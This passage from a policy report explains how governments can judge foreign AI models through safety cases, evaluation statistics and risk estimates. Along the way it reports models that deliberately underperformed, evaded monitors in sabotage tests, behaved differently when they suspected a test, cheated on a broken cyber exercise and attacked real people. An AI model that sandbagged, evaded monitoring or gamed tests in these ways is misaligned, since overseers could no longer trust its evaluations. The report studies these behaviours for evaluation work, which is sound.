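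The United States has learned about Chinese models by testing them itself. Before the pause in its reports, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need China's permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's model weights. Having the weights is in some ways better than receiving a file, since testers can see what the model does without its safeguards. But they can start only once the model is public, when criminals can download it too. They also learn nothing about models a Chinese developer keeps private or problems it noticed during training. China cannot test the strongest American models this way because their developers do not release the weights.

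## What does a safety case let a foreign reader check?

A government that cannot test a foreign model has to rely on what the developer and the home state write about it. The safety case is the most useful part of the assessment file for a sceptical reader, because the developer has to set out its reasoning step by step and the reader can point to the step that looks wrong. Careful reading can expose gaps in the reasoning but can rarely establish that the tests behind it were any good.

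### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and states the context in which the claim holds. For an AI model, Buhl and colleagues would include in that context who can use the model and how, which safeguards surround it, how long the case remains valid, and which later changes would require a new case.

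No test can confirm such a broad claim directly, so the author divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Each division needs an argument that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, cyber risk is acceptable if the risk from each type of attack is acceptable. This fails if the list of attacks is incomplete. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with an easier one. For example, a model that cannot solve a set of hacking puzzles is probably bad at breaking into real systems. This fails if the puzzles are too unlike real systems.

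Goemans and colleagues write these conditions down as "side-claims". A critical reader should probably start with them, because a single false one can invalidate the case even if every test result is correct. Authors should also list *defeaters*, which are facts that would invalidate a step in the argument, because a candid list saves a foreign reader a lot of work. One possible defeater is that attackers know better ways of prompting the model than the testers did.

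### Inability, control and trust

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, sorts a developer's possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model could not do so given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well even though it could do serious harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers that judge the model to be safe.

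Inability arguments are the most useful to a receiving state. If a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, it hardly matters who uses it or whether the developer monitors them. The argument also still holds if someone steals the weights, at least until the thief trains the model further, whereas a control argument fails as soon as the weights are stolen.

Unfortunately, inability arguments are becoming harder to make. In July 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models "High" for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons in the *GPT-5.6* system card, so it could no longer argue that they were too weak to be dangerous in those fields. It could still argue that they were below "Critical", its top level, because in tests they had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. About two months later, it could not make that argument for Astra, its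 first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Inability arguments are still possible in some areas, such as AI self-improvement, where none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the High level.

For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI has to rely on arguments about control and trustworthiness. It reports stronger refusals, tighter security and monitoring of the model's actions, and describes the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main protection against misbehaviour. OpenAI's own tests showed a weakness in both arguments. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI cautions that these results come largely from tests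 in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. A foreign reader still has to take into account that the model could mislead its testers.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting control, trustworthiness or deference arguments. Deference arguments would also require the reader to trust a second AI system in order to trust the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends very high standards of evidence in case the systems manipulate that research.

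### A cyber safety case, step by step

The template by Goemans and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, is an inability argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI could not truthfully complete it for Astra, but a developer could still use it for a weaker model or adapt it to another danger. It remains the clearest published example of how such a case is structured. Goemans and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety.

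They work through one scenario in detail, in which a "technical non-expert" uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. This person might be a data analyst or an engineer who knows little about computer security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next level up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level or higher. The table lists the claims from the top of the tree to the bottom.

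| Claim | Support the developer offers | What a foreign reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, from either known or new kinds of attack | The claims below | The page |
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan | The page for the plans; nothing in the file can show that the developer would follow them |
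| The scenarios for known attacks include the easiest ones | Risk analysis, reviewed by outside experts | The page, and knowledge of targets at home |
| Hacking puzzles are a fair stand-in for real attacks | Expert opinion, experiments with people | The puzzles and the data from the experiments |
| The pass mark separates apprentices from non-experts | Scores of people working without the model | The raw test data |
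| The model stayed below the pass mark | Test results and an independent review | The raw test data |
| The testers brought out the most the model can do | Records of their methods, transcripts, further training | The records, then access to the model |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Further training on examples of success | Access that includes retraining the model |

A foreign reader who has only the written safety case can still check some of its reasoning. The division into known and new attacks is sound because every attack is one or the other. The definition of help is more doubtful because it counts only help that lifts a person to a higher skill level. A model that let a non-expert attack a hundred companies instead of one might therefore pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a framework that covers the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

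Feakins and colleagues found another weakness by reading the diagram, which is that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because the evidence consists of plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline. Such plans may limit the damage, but they do not show what the model cannot do, so this branch of the tree isn't really an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here: harm could spread faster than the monitors can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product.

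To check the middle of the tree, the reader needs the test data. The template contains no scores, so suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the puzzles, apprentices solve 40%, and non-experts who use the model solve 25%. The developer sets the threshold at 40% and reports that the model's result is well below it. A foreign specialist would want to see which puzzles make up that 25%. If they include nearly every puzzle about the control software that runs dams, the most important result is not visible in the average. Goemans and colleagues warn that combined scores may not reflect the whole of a model's ability, and that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly. The specialist would also want to know who the human participants were and how hard they tried, because a volunteer in a study may give up sooner than a criminal would.

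Even the full data is not enough to check the claims at the bottom of the tree. A reader can see from transcripts that the model failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool, but has to work with the model itself to find out how it would have done with a better tool or more training. A large state's cyber agency might do this better than the developer, because it may hold private collections of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues list such collections as a defeater, since a hostile state could also use them.

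In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that frontier models could deceive testers by deliberately underperforming, but the Astra results show that at least one model now can when told to. Goemans and colleagues suggested checking for this by retraining the model on examples of success, which should bring out any hidden abilities, though they accepted that this could fail. Customers who only send the model questions can't run this check.

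A reader should also ask how confident the developer is in each step. The template treats every claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60% (0.95^10).

Even a sound safety case may not stay valid for long. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A receiving state that had accepted an inability argument for the first model would have needed a new argument for the second.

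### When the context changes at the border

A safety case that is correct in the home state can be wrong in the receiving state. Goemans and colleagues leave it to whoever fills in their template to describe the context of release. They mention whether the developer releases the model in stages or worldwide, and whether it publishes the weights, which it could not then take back, but they do not ask how well each country can defend itself.

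Suppose breaking into a water company in the home state takes an apprentice's skills. Tests show that the model cannot raise a non-expert to that level, so the developer concludes that water companies are safe. In the receiving state, the water company runs old control software and never changed the manufacturer's password, so a non-expert needs only a little help, which the model provides. The tests and the logic are sound, but the conclusion doesn't hold in the receiving state. Specialists there could notice this by reading the safety case, if the developer stated which defences it assumed.

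The $1,000 budget buys far more skilled help in some countries than in others, so the same "non-expert" may be more dangerous where help is cheaper. Safeguards that recognise a suspicious request in English may miss it in Swahili. The developer's plan for new kinds of attack relies on government agencies and industry groups to share information about threats. If these are all in the home state, an attack on banks in Nairobi could go unnoticed for longer.

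In the template, somebody outside the safety case decides how much risk is acceptable after weighing the model's benefits. The home state gets jobs and tax revenue from the developer, and a country that gets neither could reasonably want a stricter limit. Anthropic's policy is to judge whether the benefits "to the world" justify the risks, which would do little to reassure a country that expects few of those benefits. A receiving state should therefore treat the top claim as the home state's judgement and use the rest of the case to reach its own.

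### The Nimrod objection

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which he wrote that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

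In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the engineers and crews at the Nimrods' base, very few of whom knew it existed. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. He described a culture of "paper safety", in which thick documents gave people false confidence. He also criticised the reasoning in military safety cases generally, because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have looked for ways it might not be. This made the documents "self-fulfilling prophesies".

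This second fault is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, extended the objection to regulators. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe. Andrew Rae summarised her worry in a 2014 mailing-list discussion among safety specialists. He said she feared that a regulator who reads such an argument adopts its author's way of thinking and stops acting as an opponent. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias.

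Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied at more length in 2020. They considered confirmation bias a credible concern but thought some other objections rested on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That premise is closer to the truth for AI. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, complain that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the planes did not crash in tests. A state that receives a case written just before release would learn little about the developer's earlier design decisions.

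A foreign reader could partly correct the bias, since the receiving state earns nothing from the model's release and has strong reason to look for faults. But its specialists would still be working from evidence the developer selected.

### Review, counter-arguments and updates

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short and to be called "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Later writers have proposed other remedies, but none has much hard evidence behind it. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

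Independent review is the most established remedy. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write and review the case, and that reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Nuclear regulation goes further, because trained government inspectors judge the case. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide to what they should expect from the claims, arguments and evidence. A state that receives an AI safety case has no comparable guide.

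Another remedy is to require a case against the system as well. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues objected because the British defence ministry had already considered and rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a less ambitious version. Its example safety case, for an invented company called RobotCorp, includes a "negative account", a table of defeaters with the status of each. One entry, rated high and unresolved, is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond. A foreign specialist could use such a table as a list of questions, though it would be more convincing if somebody other than the developer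 had compiled it.

Safety engineers also insist that a safety case should be a "living document", which its authors update as they learn more. In a small example from April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it. Among other changes, the company clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A foreign ministry that had filed the first version could have relied on a test of the whole system that never took place. The home state would therefore have to send corrections as well as the original file.

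### What developers have published

By late 2026, developers had published several documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic has come closest to publishing one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on harmful aims of their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent evaluation group.

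Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, sets out numbered claims much as a safety engineer would. It claims that experience with earlier models and the company's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals, and that the model could not undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This trustworthiness argument rests on an inability argument, so it gets weaker as models become more reliable.

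Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Under its July 2026 policy, each report describes the threats the company considered, its test results, its safeguards and how well they work, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. This covers much of what a receiving state would want. The public version may leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, but Anthropic must say that it has removed something. The policy automatically requires an outside review only when a model can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the reports, asks for one.

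Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, Anthropic built a formal model only for misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that the company had left cyberattacks out of its main threats, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. A receiving state would have more reason to object, because a cyberattack may well be the first serious harm it suffers from a foreign model.

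The system card OpenAI published for Astra contains plenty of evidence, and the company corrected and extended it several times in its first month. But the card is organized mostly by topic, such as resisting manipulation or protecting young users, so readers have to piece together the argument for safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company release a model at the High level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and the company decides what is sufficient.

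*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that company policies like this are too vague for outsiders to verify, and proposes that companies commit to making safety cases at set points in development and release. It cites the British government's standard that thresholds should be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. Until they do, two governments could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

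## What does an evaluation result prove to someone who did not run the test?

A single success that others can check is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. Proving that it can't is much harder. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because of bad luck, or because the testers set the test up badly, and the score can look the same in each case. Inability arguments rest on failures, so a government reading about a failure needs to know how the testers got that result.

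### From a threat to a score

Testers begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, what resources they have, and which step they can't manage alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives an invented example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so it would be worrying if a model gave them PhD-level advice that they could follow.

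Testers can't let the group try the attack, so they need a set of tasks that stands in for it. In the example, the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong. After elicitation, the testers run the final version of the test and score the answers with an answer key, human experts or a second AI model.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which the testers should fix before they see any results. Here the threshold is 60%, the score of human novices. The test is multiple choice and probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks that ability. If the score is higher, the testers would have to investigate further, because the model might have it.

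Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while passing a hard test is good evidence that it has one. Readers can seriously misread a result if they don't know how hard the test was. For example, a model that fails to break into a well-defended bank might still be able to break into a provincial hospital with weaker defences.

### The conditions behind a number

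Suppose the only result in an assessment file is that a model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks. The model could be harmless or very dangerous, depending on what the testers counted as solving a task. If 12% is the success rate for a single attempt, and every task is equally hard, the same model would solve about 72% of the tasks with ten attempts at each (1 − 0.88^10). Testers could accurately report either figure, but attackers usually get more than one attempt, so the ten-attempt figure is often closer to what a receiving state wants to know.

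The computing budget has a similar effect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document that the network of institutes (NAAIMES) presented in Seoul in July, notes that models generally do better when testers let them reason for longer, though this costs more and helps more in some fields than in others. Results also depend on which company runs the model. Hosts may compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, so the same model can be noticeably weaker on one host than on another.

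A score can mean something very different depending on whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero, whatever it knows. That score is useful evidence about the refusals, but it does not show what a thief could do with the weights. McCaslin and colleagues cite complaints that some developers report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

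Even scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but someone who compared the new score with older multiple-choice scores would underestimate the model. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, outsiders can follow such changes only if the developer documents them.

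Test conditions also change over time within a single institute. The UK institute had allowed internet access in its cyber tests because an attacker would have it. After the Mythos 5 incident, it paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. If a model tested in November scores lower than one tested in June, the November model may be weaker, or it may have had fewer of the tools an attacker would have.

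### What forty failures can show

If testers give a model 40 independent attempts to break into a simulated company network and it fails every time, its true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long series, could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 40 straight failures is (1 − p)^40. Statisticians usually treat a rate as compatible with the result if it would produce 40 straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05 gives a p of about 7%, so the result is compatible with any true success rate up to that level.

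A much lower rate can still matter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 40 attempts in about two out of three such tests (0.99^40 ≈ 67%). But an attacker who ran that model 200 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^200). The table shows how many failures in a row it would take to reassure someone who fears an attacker with 200 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with them (95%) | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
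|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.03% | 5% |

Testers can run a short question thousands of times, but they are unlikely to repeat a hacking exercise that often if each attempt takes a model many hours. If a model fails every test of a long task, that is therefore usually weak evidence that it would also fail for an attacker who keeps trying.

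A low success rate is more reassuring in biology than in hacking, because a success is harder for the attacker to recognise. Someone who makes 200 attempts to break into a network knows at once when one works and can discard the rest. Someone with 200 different recipes for a pathogen can't tell which one is right without weeks of laboratory work on each.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the real attack. A reader needs to know both how many puzzles were tested and how many attempts the model made at each. Forty attempts at one puzzle show a lot about that puzzle but little about any other. One attempt at each of forty puzzles tests a wider range, but the model can easily fail its only attempt at a puzzle that it solves one time in ten.

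Partial success has a margin of error too. The Canadian institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's industry department) describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. In the British test of Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs (21%) went beyond the exercise. If those runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. A receiving state should be wary of a file that reports such a result as a single percentage.

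### Errors that more attempts cannot fix

The table accounts only for errors due to chance. Poor elicitation is a different kind of error, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If a broken tool stops a model from submitting its answer, the model will fail all 4,000 attempts just as it would fail all 40. After 4,000 failures, the formula would put the success rate below 0.1%, and the reader would be more confident in a false conclusion.

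Even experienced testers can set up a test incorrectly. AISI described a cyber test that its staff had accidentally misconfigured so that no model could solve it. They noticed something was wrong when the model, trying to cheat, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A less persistent model might simply have failed, and that result would not have been evidence about its ability.

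An evaluation can also overstate a model's capabilities. Testers may tune their prompts to the specific questions in the test, or the model may have seen the questions in training. The model may also find the answers online or switch off the part of the test that catches mistakes. A false alarm is less dangerous to a receiving state than false reassurance, but it could cause a diplomatic dispute about a model that is not especially capable.

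NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into separate sets to avoid fitting the prompts to the questions. Testers look closely at two to five questions, use 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the questions kept for the final score until they have finished tuning. These shares are a rule of thumb. A test with 100 questions leaves about 25 for the final score. If the model answers 21 of those correctly, the margin of error runs from about 65% to 94%, much wider than in the Canadian example. Good elicitation therefore requires a large test, which is expensive when experts have to write each question.

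A foreign specialist can learn more about elicitation from the testers' records than from the final score. Suppose successive rounds of better prompts raised a model's score from 10% to 18% and then to 27% before the testers ran out of time. The score was still climbing, so 27% is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If five further rounds had made no difference, the reader could be more confident that the model was near its limit, although a cleverer tester might still find a method nobody had tried. The developer can also report the score at several computing budgets, so that the reader can see whether it has levelled off.

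### Governments that tested the same models

Since 2024, institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises to make their tests more comparable. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the pilot as a proof of concept. The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its abilities in several languages, and on whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. Different institutes could examine the same model because anyone can download its weights. The institutes found that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could change the results.

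Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The participants gave two models with downloadable weights more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Human and AI graders also sometimes judged the same answer differently. A Kenyan official who receives refusal rates measured in English should therefore ask for the Kiswahili rates and ask how the developer graded the answers.

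In July 2025 the network published an exercise on agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants were mainly interested in problems of method, which are harder with agents because an agent's score also depends on its tools and the simulated environment it works in.

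These exercises give a receiving state good reason to ask how a test was run, but they don't provide a margin of error to apply to a new model. They used models that were already public, and none was designed to measure whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. The Australian list of participants in the language exercise also omits the United States, as does the list for the agent exercise in AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The government most likely to send an assessment file therefore had no part in two of the three comparisons, although its testing centre has since written guidance with AISI on how to read test logs.

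A receiving state could use the pilot's method. If the home state's testers also ran their tests on an older model with public weights, specialists abroad could repeat the tests on that model. Matching scores would suggest that the home state had described its method completely, though they would not prove that its testers had tried equally hard with the new model. A large gap would give the two sides something concrete to discuss.

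### What testers should write down

The network's best-practice document is the closest thing governments have to a shared list. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test before they run it, define what it measures, and explain why the tasks measure it well. They should record the model version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code, the prompts and the settings. They should also document whether safeguards were on, how they tried to get around them, which elicitation methods they tried and dropped, and how they combined several attempts into one score. They should report results with a margin of error and keep complete logs of what the model and any AI grader wrote, because an average can hide a misunderstood instruction or a refusal.

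A specialist with all this could judge whether a test was serious and perhaps repeat it. But NAAIMES wrote the document for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it omits much of what a receiving state would care about most. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies that measure how much a model helps people compared with an internet search, or how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, though NAAIMES notes that many of the practices apply to them. AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep logs but does not require them to show the logs to another government.

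STREAM is stronger on interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues revised its 28 criteria, which fall into six groups, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Many of the criteria overlap with the network's list, but others cover what the result means. Under these, the developer should state which score would show that the model has the dangerous ability, which would show that it doesn't, and whether the testers decided this before or after running the test. It should report how human participants did, who they were, and how the testers got them to try their best. It should also state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, predict how models will perform in the near future, and describe any notable disagreement about the results.

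One easily overlooked criterion is how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before it released the model. Companies test on tight commercial schedules. A foreign reader who learned that the final results arrived two days before the launch would have good reason to be more sceptical of the conclusions.

STREAM awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, so readers can compare reports. A high total does not mean that the model is safe or that the tests were good. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test, provided it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. This limit is sensible, but a ministry without specialists might easily mistake a good reporting score for a good safety score.

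The standard also covers only question-based tests in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A developer can still get credit for details that are too dangerous to publish if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This would work less well between states, because the institute would often belong to the developer's own state. The Canadian post asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer, but in an international file, their ties to their own government would matter just as much.

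### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might use this knowledge to underperform on a test of ability, known as sandbagging, or to act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. These two behaviours affect different parts of an assessment file.

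A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens results about behaviour most. If a model refuses to sabotage a company's files while it suspects a test, the reader doesn't know what it would do with real files. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found no flagrant misbehaviour but many signs that the model suspected a test. Apollo therefore concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quotes. An accurate summary that mentioned only the lack of flagrant misbehaviour would have misled readers.

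A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. Anthropic has examined the model's internal activity to try to measure how suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) relays the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct for the effect. An obvious first step would be to compare the runs in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't, but at 96% only four runs in every hundred would be in the second group.

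A model may also behave worse if it believes nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which the model had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. A foreign reader should do the same, and should give little weight to good behaviour from a model that suspected a test.

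Experts with direct access to the models can disagree about what a result shows. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations that followed the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A government with only a table of results could not tell which explanation was right.

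In its document, the network asks evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the results. The network adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Transcripts may also become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

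Results about ability are more reliable, at least when the model succeeds. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it identified the network as a test environment. The reader still needs to rule out cheating and check that the task was realistic.

A failed test proves less than it used to, because the model may have held back. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. OpenAI's later finding that Astra could underperform undetected does not show that it held back in its ordinary evaluations. A failed test is still evidence of inability, but the reader should ask whether the testers looked for hidden ability,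 for example by retraining the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires both a safety margin for the limits of the assessment and elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model (Apollo Research, 2026). Some developers now report on sandbagging separately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes less than a page on test awareness and sandbagging in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

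## Can the risk be stated as an estimate that another state could use?

A government wants to know how much harm a model could do to its hospitals, banks and power stations. The model's score on a hacking test doesn't measure that harm, so somebody also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how much more often they will succeed with the model's help, and how much damage each success will do. A home state can produce a very rough figure this way for some kinds of misuse, but a receiving state can use the figure only if it can see how the home state arrived at it.

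### From a test score to a yearly loss

For misuse, the basic calculation is a multiplication:

added harm per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals try to shut down a large company's computers 100 times a year. A new model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and each success costs $1 billion. The model therefore adds an average of one successful attack every two years, or $0.5 billion a year in expected losses (100 × 0.005 × $1 billion).

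The test result bears mainly on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it doesn't measure that chance directly. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, someone still has to judge how much that would change a criminal's chances against a real company. The number of attempts has to come from crime records, and the harm from economic studies.

The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, although a helpful model may attract new criminals. If attempts doubled to 200, there would be three successes a year instead of one, and the added harm would be $2 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by subtracting the yearly harm without the model from the yearly harm with it. It then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted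 access as less, and published weights can count as more.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the true value of each factor lies, with 90% confidence, between a third of the best guess and three times it, and that the three errors are independent and lognormally distributed (a bell curve on a scale of ratios). The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in either direction, so the estimate of $0.5 billion becomes a range from about $75 million to $3.4 billion.

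The factor is 6.7 rather than 27 (3 × 3 × 3) because an overestimate of one factor will often partly cancel an underestimate of another. The errors don't cancel in this way if they tend to go in the same direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the extreme case, where all three errors rise and fall together, the range runs from $19 million to $13.5 billion.

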